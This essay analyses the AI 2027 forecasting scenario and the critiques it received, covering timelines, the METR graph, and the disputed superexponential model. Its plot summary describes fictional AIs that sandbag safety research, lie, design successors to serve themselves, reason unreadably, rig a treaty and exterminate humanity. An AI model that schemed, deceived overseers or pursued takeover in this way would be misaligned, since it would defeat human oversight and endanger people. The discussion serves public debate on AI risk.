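# Gary Marcus and Other Skeptics on the AI 2027 Scenario

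## What does AI 2027 predict, and on what basis?

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, online on 3 April 2025. The story starts in mid-2025 and follows an American company that uses AI to automate its own AI research. The research speeds up until the company has a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Readers choose between two endings. In one, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and humanity later dies out. In the other, it arrives in April 2028 and humans narrowly keep control. Its research appendices give forecasts of computing power, security, the goals AIs might acquire, and the timing of AI advances.

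Five people signed AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he foresaw chatbots that reason step by step and American limits on chip exports. AI 2027 is in effect its sequel. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that he wrote a first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, handled computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

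### The story

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* centres on a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, look impressive in selected examples but often fail in practice. Companies still find uses for them, above all in coding. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has Agent-1, a model that is good at many things, especially helping with AI research.

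The rest of the scenario depends on a number that AI 2027 calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier applies only to progress on algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates makes up about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate.

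| Date in the scenario | System | Ability | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Fast on well-specified coding problems, bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost as good as top human experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Better at AI research than any human | 50 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Far beyond the best human AI researchers | not stated |

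In AI 2027, two inventions separate Agent-3 from Agent-2. One lets the model reason in long strings of internal numbers instead of written words, which carries more information but leaves people unable to read its reasoning. The other is a training loop in which OpenBrain uses a great deal of computing power to get unusually good answers out of a model, trains a new model to give answers of that quality with less computing power, and repeats. The company then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier on algorithmic progress reaches only 4, because experiments still take time and choosing the right ones is a separate skill. Once the AIs acquire that skill, the multiplier rises to 10 in June and 50 in September, when OpenBrain makes roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week.

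In the scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2 (the numbers that make up the trained model) in February 2027 and stays a few months behind from then on, so whenever someone proposes slowing down, others object that China will catch up.

Meanwhile, the training goes wrong because it mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and rewards honesty only where someone can check. Agent-3 becomes eager to look good, and Agent-4 develops aims of its own. Agent-4 holds back on the safety research that might expose it and plans to design Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Researchers collect warning signs, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo to The New York Times. The story splits when a joint committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

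In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials by giving excellent advice, and by mid-2028 it effectively runs OpenBrain. Robot factories fill special economic zones and produce a million robots a month by the end of that year. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose what looks like a peace treaty, under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor. That successor inherits the aims of the two misaligned AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

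In the "slowdown" ending, the same vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memory, questions isolated copies separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it multiplies progress by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The President partly offsets this by forcing rival American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. An aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, arrives in April 2028, a treaty with China follows, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. The AI Futures Project says this branch rests on optimistic technical assumptions. Lifland told AXRP that the team also tried to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months was too short to solve the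 problem, but could not make the politics believable.

### What the authors said they were doing

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call their scenario a "best guess" about what superhuman AI might bring. They write that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so they chose to be concrete and quantitative, even though this meant depicting only "one of many possible futures". They recommend neither of its two endings and write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They also offered prize money for the best rival scenarios.

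Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the finished version and began again. The text draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They are franker about the result in the foreword to the PDF edition than on the website, conceding that "much of this is guesswork", though informed by interviews, background research and a good forecasting record.

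The AI Futures Project is less confident about the part of its forecast after 2026. Up to the end of that year, it mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI itself begins to change those trends in the scenario, which the group says makes progress much less predictable. The story has AI advance during 2027 from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, but the group thought a pace about five times slower or faster was plausible.

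A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, a problem Lifland discussed with AXRP. On the large questions, such as whether the AIs turn out misaligned and how far governments get involved, the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. On smaller ones it had to pick something. Lifland put the chance that AIs would acquire the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20%. The team also didn't simply choose the most likely event for each month, since that would produce a future with too few surprises. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A month-by-month best guess would always leave it out, even though it is more likely than not to happen within three years.

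### The superhuman coder and the two forecasting methods

Everything in the scenario from March 2027 onward depends on the arrival of the superhuman coder, which is roughly an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coders, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast*, the appendix on dates (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), specifies that the company developing it must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must on average finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include deciding which experiments are worth running.

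To judge how far off such a system was, they relied heavily on a measure from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person rather than the AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. METR had found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster from 2024 on, although the faster rate was based on few data points.

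The first forecasting method, "time horizon extension", carries this trend forward until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. The forecasters disagreed widely about its length. Lifland's central estimate was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours to a year, Lifland's estimate is about sixteen doublings from 15 minutes and Jurkovic's about ten. They put the current doubling time at four and a half months. If that stayed constant, AI would reach Jurkovic's horizon in late 2028 and Lifland's in 2031. Their simulations give an earlier median of 2027 for both, mainly because they let AI speed up research along the way and assign a 40 to 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Smaller corrections account for the cost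 and speed of the AIs and for the lead of companies' internal models over public ones.

The second method, "Benchmarks and gaps", begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR has also timed human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past high scores and projected that AIs would roughly match the best humans in 2026. An AI that did well on RE-Bench would still be far from able to do the job, so they listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland's central estimates included 18 months to get to month-long tasks, 3 to handle very large codebases, 6 to work from a vague description without ready-made tests, and 5.5 for unforeseen difficulties. The model adds up these estimates and then shortens the total, again because AI is expected to speed up the work.

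Lifland, Jurkovic, and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch each made forecasts. The appendix combines the three FutureSearch forecasts into one. The table's last row includes each forecaster's adjustment for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy. Brackets show 80% intervals.

| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
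| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The team did not derive the story's dates from these numbers. Lifland told AXRP that they finished the timelines work late, that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and that the forecast served mainly to explain their reasoning. They did use a companion forecast, of how fast AI would advance once it had automated coding, to help space out the milestones.

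### Why the story says 2027 and the forecasts say later

The title uses 2027, although none of the adjusted forecasts in the table has 2027 as its median. The explanation is the difference between a mode and a median. The *mode* is the single most likely year, while the *median* is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 25% spread thinly over the 2030s, and 20% later or never. The mode is 2027, the single most likely year. The median is 2029, because the cumulative chance is 45% by the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029. The forecaster also thinks there is a 70% chance that the invention will not have arrived by the end of 2027. Statisticians call this distribution right-skewed because it stretches much further after the peak than before it.

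According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 when the scenario was published, and Lifland's was 2031. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the writing began. At the launch, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode (the year he considered most likely) "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

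Readers did not always get that version. In a New York Times column from the week of the launch, which the Malaysian paper The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo predicted AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The front page had no note about modes and medians until November 2025. By then the authors' medians had moved later. A year afterwards, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned the forecast for automated AI research to 2027.

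### Reception

AI 2027 reached many people who don't usually read AI forecasts. The New York Times followed its column on the launch with Ross Douthat's long podcast interview of Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Vice President JD Vance later told Douthat on the same podcast that he had read the paper. The critical essay *se gyges response to ai 2027* quotes that exchange and complains that readers were taking the scenario more as a warning about competition with China than about unsafe AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) also mentions Vance and reports that the scenario attracted considerable attention among AI researchers. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, say that millions of people have read it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, recommended it on the scenario's front page.

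Critics objected immediately. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told the Times columnist that the forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence, according to the column as reprinted in The Star. Because a vice president had read the scenario, other sceptics thought it worth answering at length. They made three criticisms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called it fiction presented as science. The pseudonymous physicist titotal examined the timelines model and argued that the accelerating growth curve it uses to extrapolate had little justification and fitted past data poorly, and that the code also had problems. Marcus and others also argued that AI systems are too unreliable to take over research on anything like this schedule.

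## Is AI 2027 a forecast or a work of fiction?

AI 2027 is both a forecast and a work of fiction. Its appendices give probabilities for dates, and its main text tells a story about one way events could go. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, an essay from May 2025, Gary Marcus argues that readers take the story for science because the authors tell it so well. He says the authors have "chops", supports their aim of getting people to act on the risks of AI, and accepts their description of error-prone agents in mid-2025. He also finds one appendix "thoughtful" and thinks it makes a decent case that superhuman coding might arrive by 2027, but he thinks the story goes far beyond what that appendix can support.

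### How the story persuades

The novelist Ewan Morrison helped Marcus identify the literary devices in AI 2027. One is to change the subject when a reader might want to know how Agent-3 works. The story cuts to the President and his advisers, who have seen the system at a briefing and agree that AGI is probably near. The story also describes the AIs in more human terms as the plot advances. Interactive graphs and citations make it look like science, which reminds Marcus of Michael Crichton's novels.

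AI 2027 was openly written to be a gripping story. Lifland told the New York Times columnist, in the article that The Star reprinted, that the team took what they expected to happen and "tried to make it engaging". He told AXRP that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument, and that they are more likely to finish it. Marcus could agree with all of this, but he worries that the story form makes the scenario more convincing without adding evidence.

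He mentions in passing an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail fits what we know about Linda, but it can't make the statement more likely to be true.

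The detail in AI 2027 can mislead readers about how likely its scenario is. Many readers will find "superhuman AI arrives by 2030, after China steals a model in February 2027 and a committee votes 6–4 to carry on" easier to believe than "superhuman AI arrives by 2030", even though the longer version can't be more likely.

Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks the detail is worth including anyway. The AI Futures Project says that writing out the whole scenario exposed questions its team had missed, and that concrete public predictions let people check years later who was right. It compares the exercise to the American military gaming out a war over Taiwan. These are good reasons for specialists to write and debate scenarios, but a scenario is less helpful to a lay reader, who sees one vivid future and has no equally vivid alternative to compare it with.

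The Times columnist saw a related risk that a dramatic story will miss duller outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well. Ali Farhadi complained in the same article that the forecast lacked scientific grounding, but he offered no further argument, so his complaint is little more than one expert's opinion.

### Did the authors leave out the alternatives?

Marcus complains that AI 2027 describes no other scenarios and doesn't estimate how likely others are. The complaint is wrong about dates, as he shows later in his own essay. He points out that all three forecasts in the graph at the top of the timelines appendix allow for superhuman coding arriving much later, even after 2050, and that only one gives even odds of it arriving by 2027. Few readers of the story would have looked for this uncertainty in the appendix.

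He has a better case about the plot. The two endings share everything up to October 2027, and AI 2027 offers no set of alternative stories with probabilities. Lifland later told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. So even if everything else in the "race" ending came true, its writers thought extinction was roughly as likely as not.

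The AI Futures Project had asked other people to write alternatives to AI 2027. In a round-up of reactions from spring 2025, it discussed one by a writer called Yitzi, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The project replied that this could well happen. If three such shocks each have a 30% chance, a story built from likely events leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made much the same point in April 2025. Harms wrote that the scenario's writers had picked the most plausible next step each time, and that as far as he could tell none of them expected events to move that fast.

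They also took bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against $100 that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The sums are small, but taking these bets means treating AI 2027 as a forecast that can be checked against events.

Marcus offered an alternative in a two-hour debate with Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, in June 2025. The contents list of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025) includes "Gary's Alternative Scenario", a shift to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. It also lists arguments over the superhuman coder, the reliability of benchmarks and the slow arrival of driverless cars. According to the episode's description, Marcus argued that AI still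 hadn't solved basic problems of cognition that he had raised in 2001. Lifland had hoped for more contributions of this kind and told AXRP he was disappointed by how little good work had built on the scenario.

### Eight lottery tickets

Marcus's best-known argument against the scenario is a multiplication. Suppose the dark ending needs eight things to go a certain way, each has a 5% chance, and they are statistically independent. Then the chance of all eight is

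0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus calls the 5% generous and concludes that the chance of this ending within a decade is "indistinguishable from zero". He is, he says, far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

He doesn't list the eight conditions, but he mentions candidates such as making AI reliable, inventing new techniques, particular political choices, the motives of future machines, and humans being defeated without fighting back. He also doesn't say where the 5% comes from, though the answer depends almost entirely on it.

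| Chance of each condition | Chance of all eight, if independent |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Raising each probability from 5% to 50% makes the result 100 million times larger, and at about 92% each, the whole story has about an even chance of happening. Marcus's general reason for low numbers is the AI field's long record of missed deadlines. That record is relevant to whether a technique arrives on time, but it is little help in judging, for instance, whether the American government would get closely involved with a company building superhuman AI.

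Marcus says he assumes independence for simplicity, but the assumption greatly affects the result. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first condition by the chance of each later one given that the earlier ones have happened. An AI that had automated research, for example, would make further breakthroughs more likely. If the first condition has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are met, the product is about 1%, some 270 million times Marcus's figure. Dependence can also make the scenario less likely, since a frightening enough AI might make governments more willing to stop.

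Some of the steps also have substitutes, though multiplying their probabilities treats each one as necessary. Lifland told AXRP that the authors consider disaster overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, and that the biological weapon is just the method they wrote down. Similarly, if one of Agent-3's new techniques failed, another could take its place.

It is also unclear what the tiny number is the probability of. If it is the probability that AI 2027 comes true in every detail, nobody disputes that it is small. The authors gave the AIs' specific goals only a 10 or 20% chance. But a low probability for one route to superhuman AI doesn't establish how likely it is to arrive by a certain date by any route.

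The story could also happen late, as Marcus half expects. If good research agents fail to appear by the end of 2025, he writes, the rest of the scenario "gets moved back", and he thinks AI 2027 underestimates the time left to prepare "by years if not decades". Suppose each of the eight conditions has a 50% chance of being met on schedule and a 90% chance of being met eventually. Multiplying as in the table gives a 0.4% chance that the story happens on time and a 43% chance that it ever happens. Marcus also says that the scenario falls apart if any single step never happens, and that AIs may never go completely beyond human control. This is a claim about danger rather than dates, and it needs a separate argument from the multiplication.

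### From one Agent to the next

Marcus makes a stronger argument when he asks how OpenBrain gets from each Agent to its successor. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and never stops learning, which would solve a problem researchers have worked on for a long time. Agent-3 follows two months later thanks to "neuralese recurrence" and "iterated distillation and amplification", which Marcus likens to the positronic brain in Star Trek. Agent-4 makes large advances in algorithms, but AI 2027 doesn't say what they are. Marcus points out that by May 2025 people had been waiting more than two years for GPT-5.

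He is wrong to treat the two terms as made-up jargon, since AI 2027 explains both in expandable boxes. "Neuralese" is Agent-3's reasoning in numbers instead of words, and AI 2027 cites a 2024 paper by Meta researchers who had tried it. "Iterated distillation and amplification" is Agent-3's training loop, and the example given is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. But AI 2027 cannot show that either technique would work in a frontier model by March 2027.

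A forecaster doesn't always need to know the mechanism. People correctly predicted decades of cheaper computing by extending a trend, though they couldn't have named the inventions that would make it happen. AI 2027 also extends a trend, using specific inventions as plausible stand-ins for whatever the labs come up with. The gaps between its Agents are short because it assumes that AI speeds up research, an assumption that drew a more precise objection than Marcus's.

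Steve Newman, whose essay the AI Futures Project answered in its round-up, called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous and leaves the other 10% unchanged, the whole goes only ten times faster. Newman read AI 2027's takeoff appendix as fitting about a century of ordinary research into a year or so, a speed-up of around 250. At most 0.4% of the work could then continue at its old pace, and Newman expected at least one bottleneck to be bigger than that.

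The AI 2027 team endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that by the time the largest speed-ups occur, the AIs are by assumption better than the best human researchers at everything, so no human task remains to hold them back. Computing power for experiments could still be a bottleneck, but Greenblatt guessed that an AI with much better judgement about which experiments to run could get over a hundred times more out of the same computers. He based this on extending the gap between average and excellent human researchers well past the human range, and admitted that this looks aggressive. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that how quickly AIs improve at this kind of judgement was the most important parameter for a fast takeoff, and that hardly anyone had studied it in public. AI 2027 therefore offers a mechanism for the speed-ups, but it was published with very little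 data on the most important part, the rate at which this judgement improves.

### Does the scenario speed up the race?

AI 2027 is partly meant as a warning about an arms race, but Marcus thinks it has made the race worse. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money on the belief that AGI is imminent, and he calls scenarios like this one "practically marketing materials" for them. He adds that the plot about Chinese spies appeals to hawks in both the US and China. He would prefer a large international effort on AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and says the scenario never even considers working with China. That last claim is too strong, since both endings contain a treaty with China. However, the treaty comes only after superintelligence, and in the "race" ending the AIs have rigged it.

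The blogger SE Gyges went further in an August 2025 essay called "AGI: Probably Not 2027", which a LessWrong user reposted with comments as *se gyges response to ai 2027*. Gyges calls the scenario a funding pitch for OpenAI. The company had spent about $9 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion and was trying to raise $40 billion. That makes sense only if future research pays off enormously, as it does in AI 2027, where OpenBrain is worth $8 trillion by October 2027. Gyges doesn't accuse Kokotajlo of promoting his former employer on purpose, but thinks he can't see outside its view of the world. The commenter objected that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, and that AI 2027 says in a footnote that its authors hope the story won't come true. Gyges answered that leaving proves one serious disagreement, and that Kokotajlo could still share OpenAI's other assumptions.

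That is a reason to check those assumptions, but, as Gyges concedes, it doesn't make them false. The scenario would also be a strange pitch to investors, since the AI kills them in the ending the authors thought more likely.

Neither critic shows that the scenario changed what anyone did. Gyges's main evidence is the interview in which Vice President Vance mentioned the paper and worried about China, but Vance could easily have had that worry before reading it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, so investors could have heard the prediction without AI 2027. Marcus would say that the prediction sounds more credible from outsiders, which is plausible but very hard to measure.

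The authors don't appear to have directly answered the charge that AI 2027 is fiction. The AI Futures Project lists its blog posts up to January 2026, and none is about this charge. The closest title, from July 2025, concerns a separate worry that writing about misaligned AI might teach AIs to be misaligned. Their next big scenario, AI 2040, is perhaps an indirect reply. Before it was published, Lifland told AXRP that it would show the American government acting as the authors hope it will, with recommendations for international coordination.

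### The dispute over the title

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on social media that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said the authors' timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since lengthened a bit, to around 2030 with a lot of uncertainty. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated this as a retraction. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, felt cheated. Marcus also argued that America had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) ranked the episode first and included the response "bro what" from an OpenAI employee known as Roon.

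Kokotajlo's defence was that 2027 was the authors' mode, and that their medians were already later at publication. The record supports this. According to the AI Futures Project, he announced in February 2025, two months before the launch, that his median had moved from 2027 to 2028. The front page originally had a footnote, quoted in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, which said that the story showed "something like our mode" and that the median was somewhat later. Scott Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

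But far more people see a title than a footnote, and the New York Times column had printed Kokotajlo's "by the end of 2027 or so" without mentioning medians, although he says he had explained them to the columnist. On 22 November, AI 2027 added a paragraph about modes and medians to the main text of its front page. Lifland later acknowledged on the podcast AXRP that the name had helped focus attention on the date more than the team had expected.

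Marcus also overstated what Kokotajlo had conceded. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade, and that it was not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. But a median of around 2030 means roughly even odds of AGI by about that year, and a substantial chance of it before 2029.

The confusion returned in January 2026, when several newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their prediction. One of these stories, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, did say that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. That month, the AI Futures Project published a clarification objecting that some articles implied the authors had once been confident of 2027, and that others compared the old mode with a new median. That comparison exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI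 had moved by a little over two years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measured from 2027 the delay looks like almost four. The authors accepted part of the blame, saying they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

The forecasts had been moving later, but in mid-2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the authors' timelines had hardly changed, becoming slightly shorter.

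## Does AI 2027 extrapolate too much from one benchmark?

In his essay on AI 2027, Marcus complains that the scenario bases its numbers on an "overly charitable read" of a flawed graph and assumes that every exponential will go on forever. The graph, from METR, plots AI models' time horizons (the length of task they can complete) against their release dates. Both of AI 2027's forecasting methods use it.

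In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis admire METR's collection of programming problems but think the graph's vertical axis makes little sense. The time people need for a task depends on many things besides its difficulty for an AI, such as the length of the passage when the task is counting words. METR gave GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes at 50% success. Marcus and Davis think one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks would give it a horizon of 30 seconds and another set would give it 20 minutes, so they conclude that the graph can't support predictions.

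That conclusion is too strong. If the choice of tasks can change the measured horizon 40-fold, the difference is a little over five doublings, or about two years at the four and a half months per doubling that AI 2027 assumed. Two years matters a lot to a forecast about 2027, but the trend would still be informative. The problem is worse if AIs improve at different rates on different kinds of task, because then no single correction would work for all of them.

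Marcus and Davis also object that METR tested only software tasks. This matters less for the scenario's superhuman coder, which only has to write software, than for the later stages of the scenario. A commenter at Transformer thought the objection was probably wrong, citing a July 2025 follow-up in which METR looked at other fields. It is less clear whether METR's tasks resemble the work of an AI company's engineers, which rarely comes with precise instructions and ready-made tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and says METR timed too few people, mostly its own peers. *How to game the METR plot* warns against drawing large conclusions about timelines from just 14 task samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR's fitted curve gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two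 to four hours.

The forecast also goes far beyond the data. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take people ten work-years, which is 2,500 times as long as eight hours.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a 2026 essay on a newer version of the graph, Marcus compares endless exponentials to a baby who doubles in weight in four months and will not keep doubling until college. But AI 2027's appendix gave a 10% chance that growth would slow down, and assumed that computing power would grow more slowly from 2029. The trend also did not flatten after AI 2027 was published. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024, but expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

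### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 the physicist titotal published a more precise critique, almost as long as the timelines appendix, after working through the simulation code and asking Lifland to check a draft for errors. In it, titotal mainly objected to the superexponential curve, to which Lifland had given a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%. A superexponential curve is any curve that grows faster than an exponential. In theirs, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The appendix gives no equation for this curve, so titotal derived one.

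Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the length of the first doubling, and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The first doubling takes T₀, the second T₀(1 − α), the third T₀(1 − α)², and so on. Adding up this geometric series, n doublings take

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

Solving for n and substituting into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ gives

H(t) = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

With the appendix's central values of H₀ = 15 minutes, T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, this is

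H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

where t is in months. At 45 months the bracket reaches zero, and because the exponent is negative, the horizon becomes infinite. The doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 45 months. Counting from March 2025, that is December 2028. The date depends only on T₀/α, so it is the same whatever the starting horizon. When titotal asked for the horizon in 2030, the formula returned a complex number.

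The table gives the number of months needed to reach each forecaster's required horizon, before any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Jurkovic: 1.5 work-months | Lifland: 10 work-years | Infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% (AI 2027) | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months at a constant doubling time, but only eight on the superexponential curve. The curve makes the forecast much less sensitive to the question the forecasters disagreed about most, and much more sensitive to α. They had fixed α at 10% in every simulation without explaining why. When Lifland let it vary in a May 2025 update, his medians moved by only about a month. But uncertainty in both directions can largely cancel out in a median, so this doesn't show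 that 10% was a good central value.

A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. In the formula above, the change adds about 36 doublings but delays Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months. Lifland answered that anyone who starts from a much lower horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, since the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but the original code used one fixed probability. His update made superexponential growth more likely to begin as horizons lengthen.

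### Is there a good reason to expect this shape?

The appendix cited METR's shorter doubling time since 2024. titotal replied that a faster ordinary exponential fits this just as well, as does a one-off gain from training models to act as agents, a possibility METR had raised. Another argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion, because if GPT-4 was released seven months after training and a later model only one month after, release dates make progress look faster than it was. Lifland withdrew the argument.

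The best argument that each doubling of AI's time horizon should be easier than the last is that someone who can reliably manage a one-month project needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may take more. titotal doubted that this carries over to AIs, which learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones. With the central settings, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, even before AI speeds up research. titotal asked what could cause that, since computing power, data and staff would barely change in that time. Lifland thought that such a step might need very little extra ability, much less than going from one day to ten.

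Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later argued that each doubling eventually becomes easier because an AI that can keep noticing and correcting its own mistakes can, in principle, carry on indefinitely. Redwood thinks this is already happening for software tasks whose results are easy to check. This makes some acceleration plausible, at least for such tasks, but it doesn't support 10% over 5% or establish when the acceleration begins for the messier work of AI research.

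### What the code did

The supposedly exponential version of the forecast was also superexponential, because the simulation assumes that AI speeds up research in every version. Lifland agreed that the appendix should have made this clear.

titotal then ran the equation for this speed-up backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate in the appendix was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. A commenter suggested separating the human contribution from the AI contribution and letting only the latter grow exponentially, which would repair the past without ruling out a rapid speed-up later. Lifland replied that he and Kokotajlo hadn't had time to examine this criticism closely, and that the size of the speed-up seemed reasonable to them. It was the part of the model that they would later revise most.

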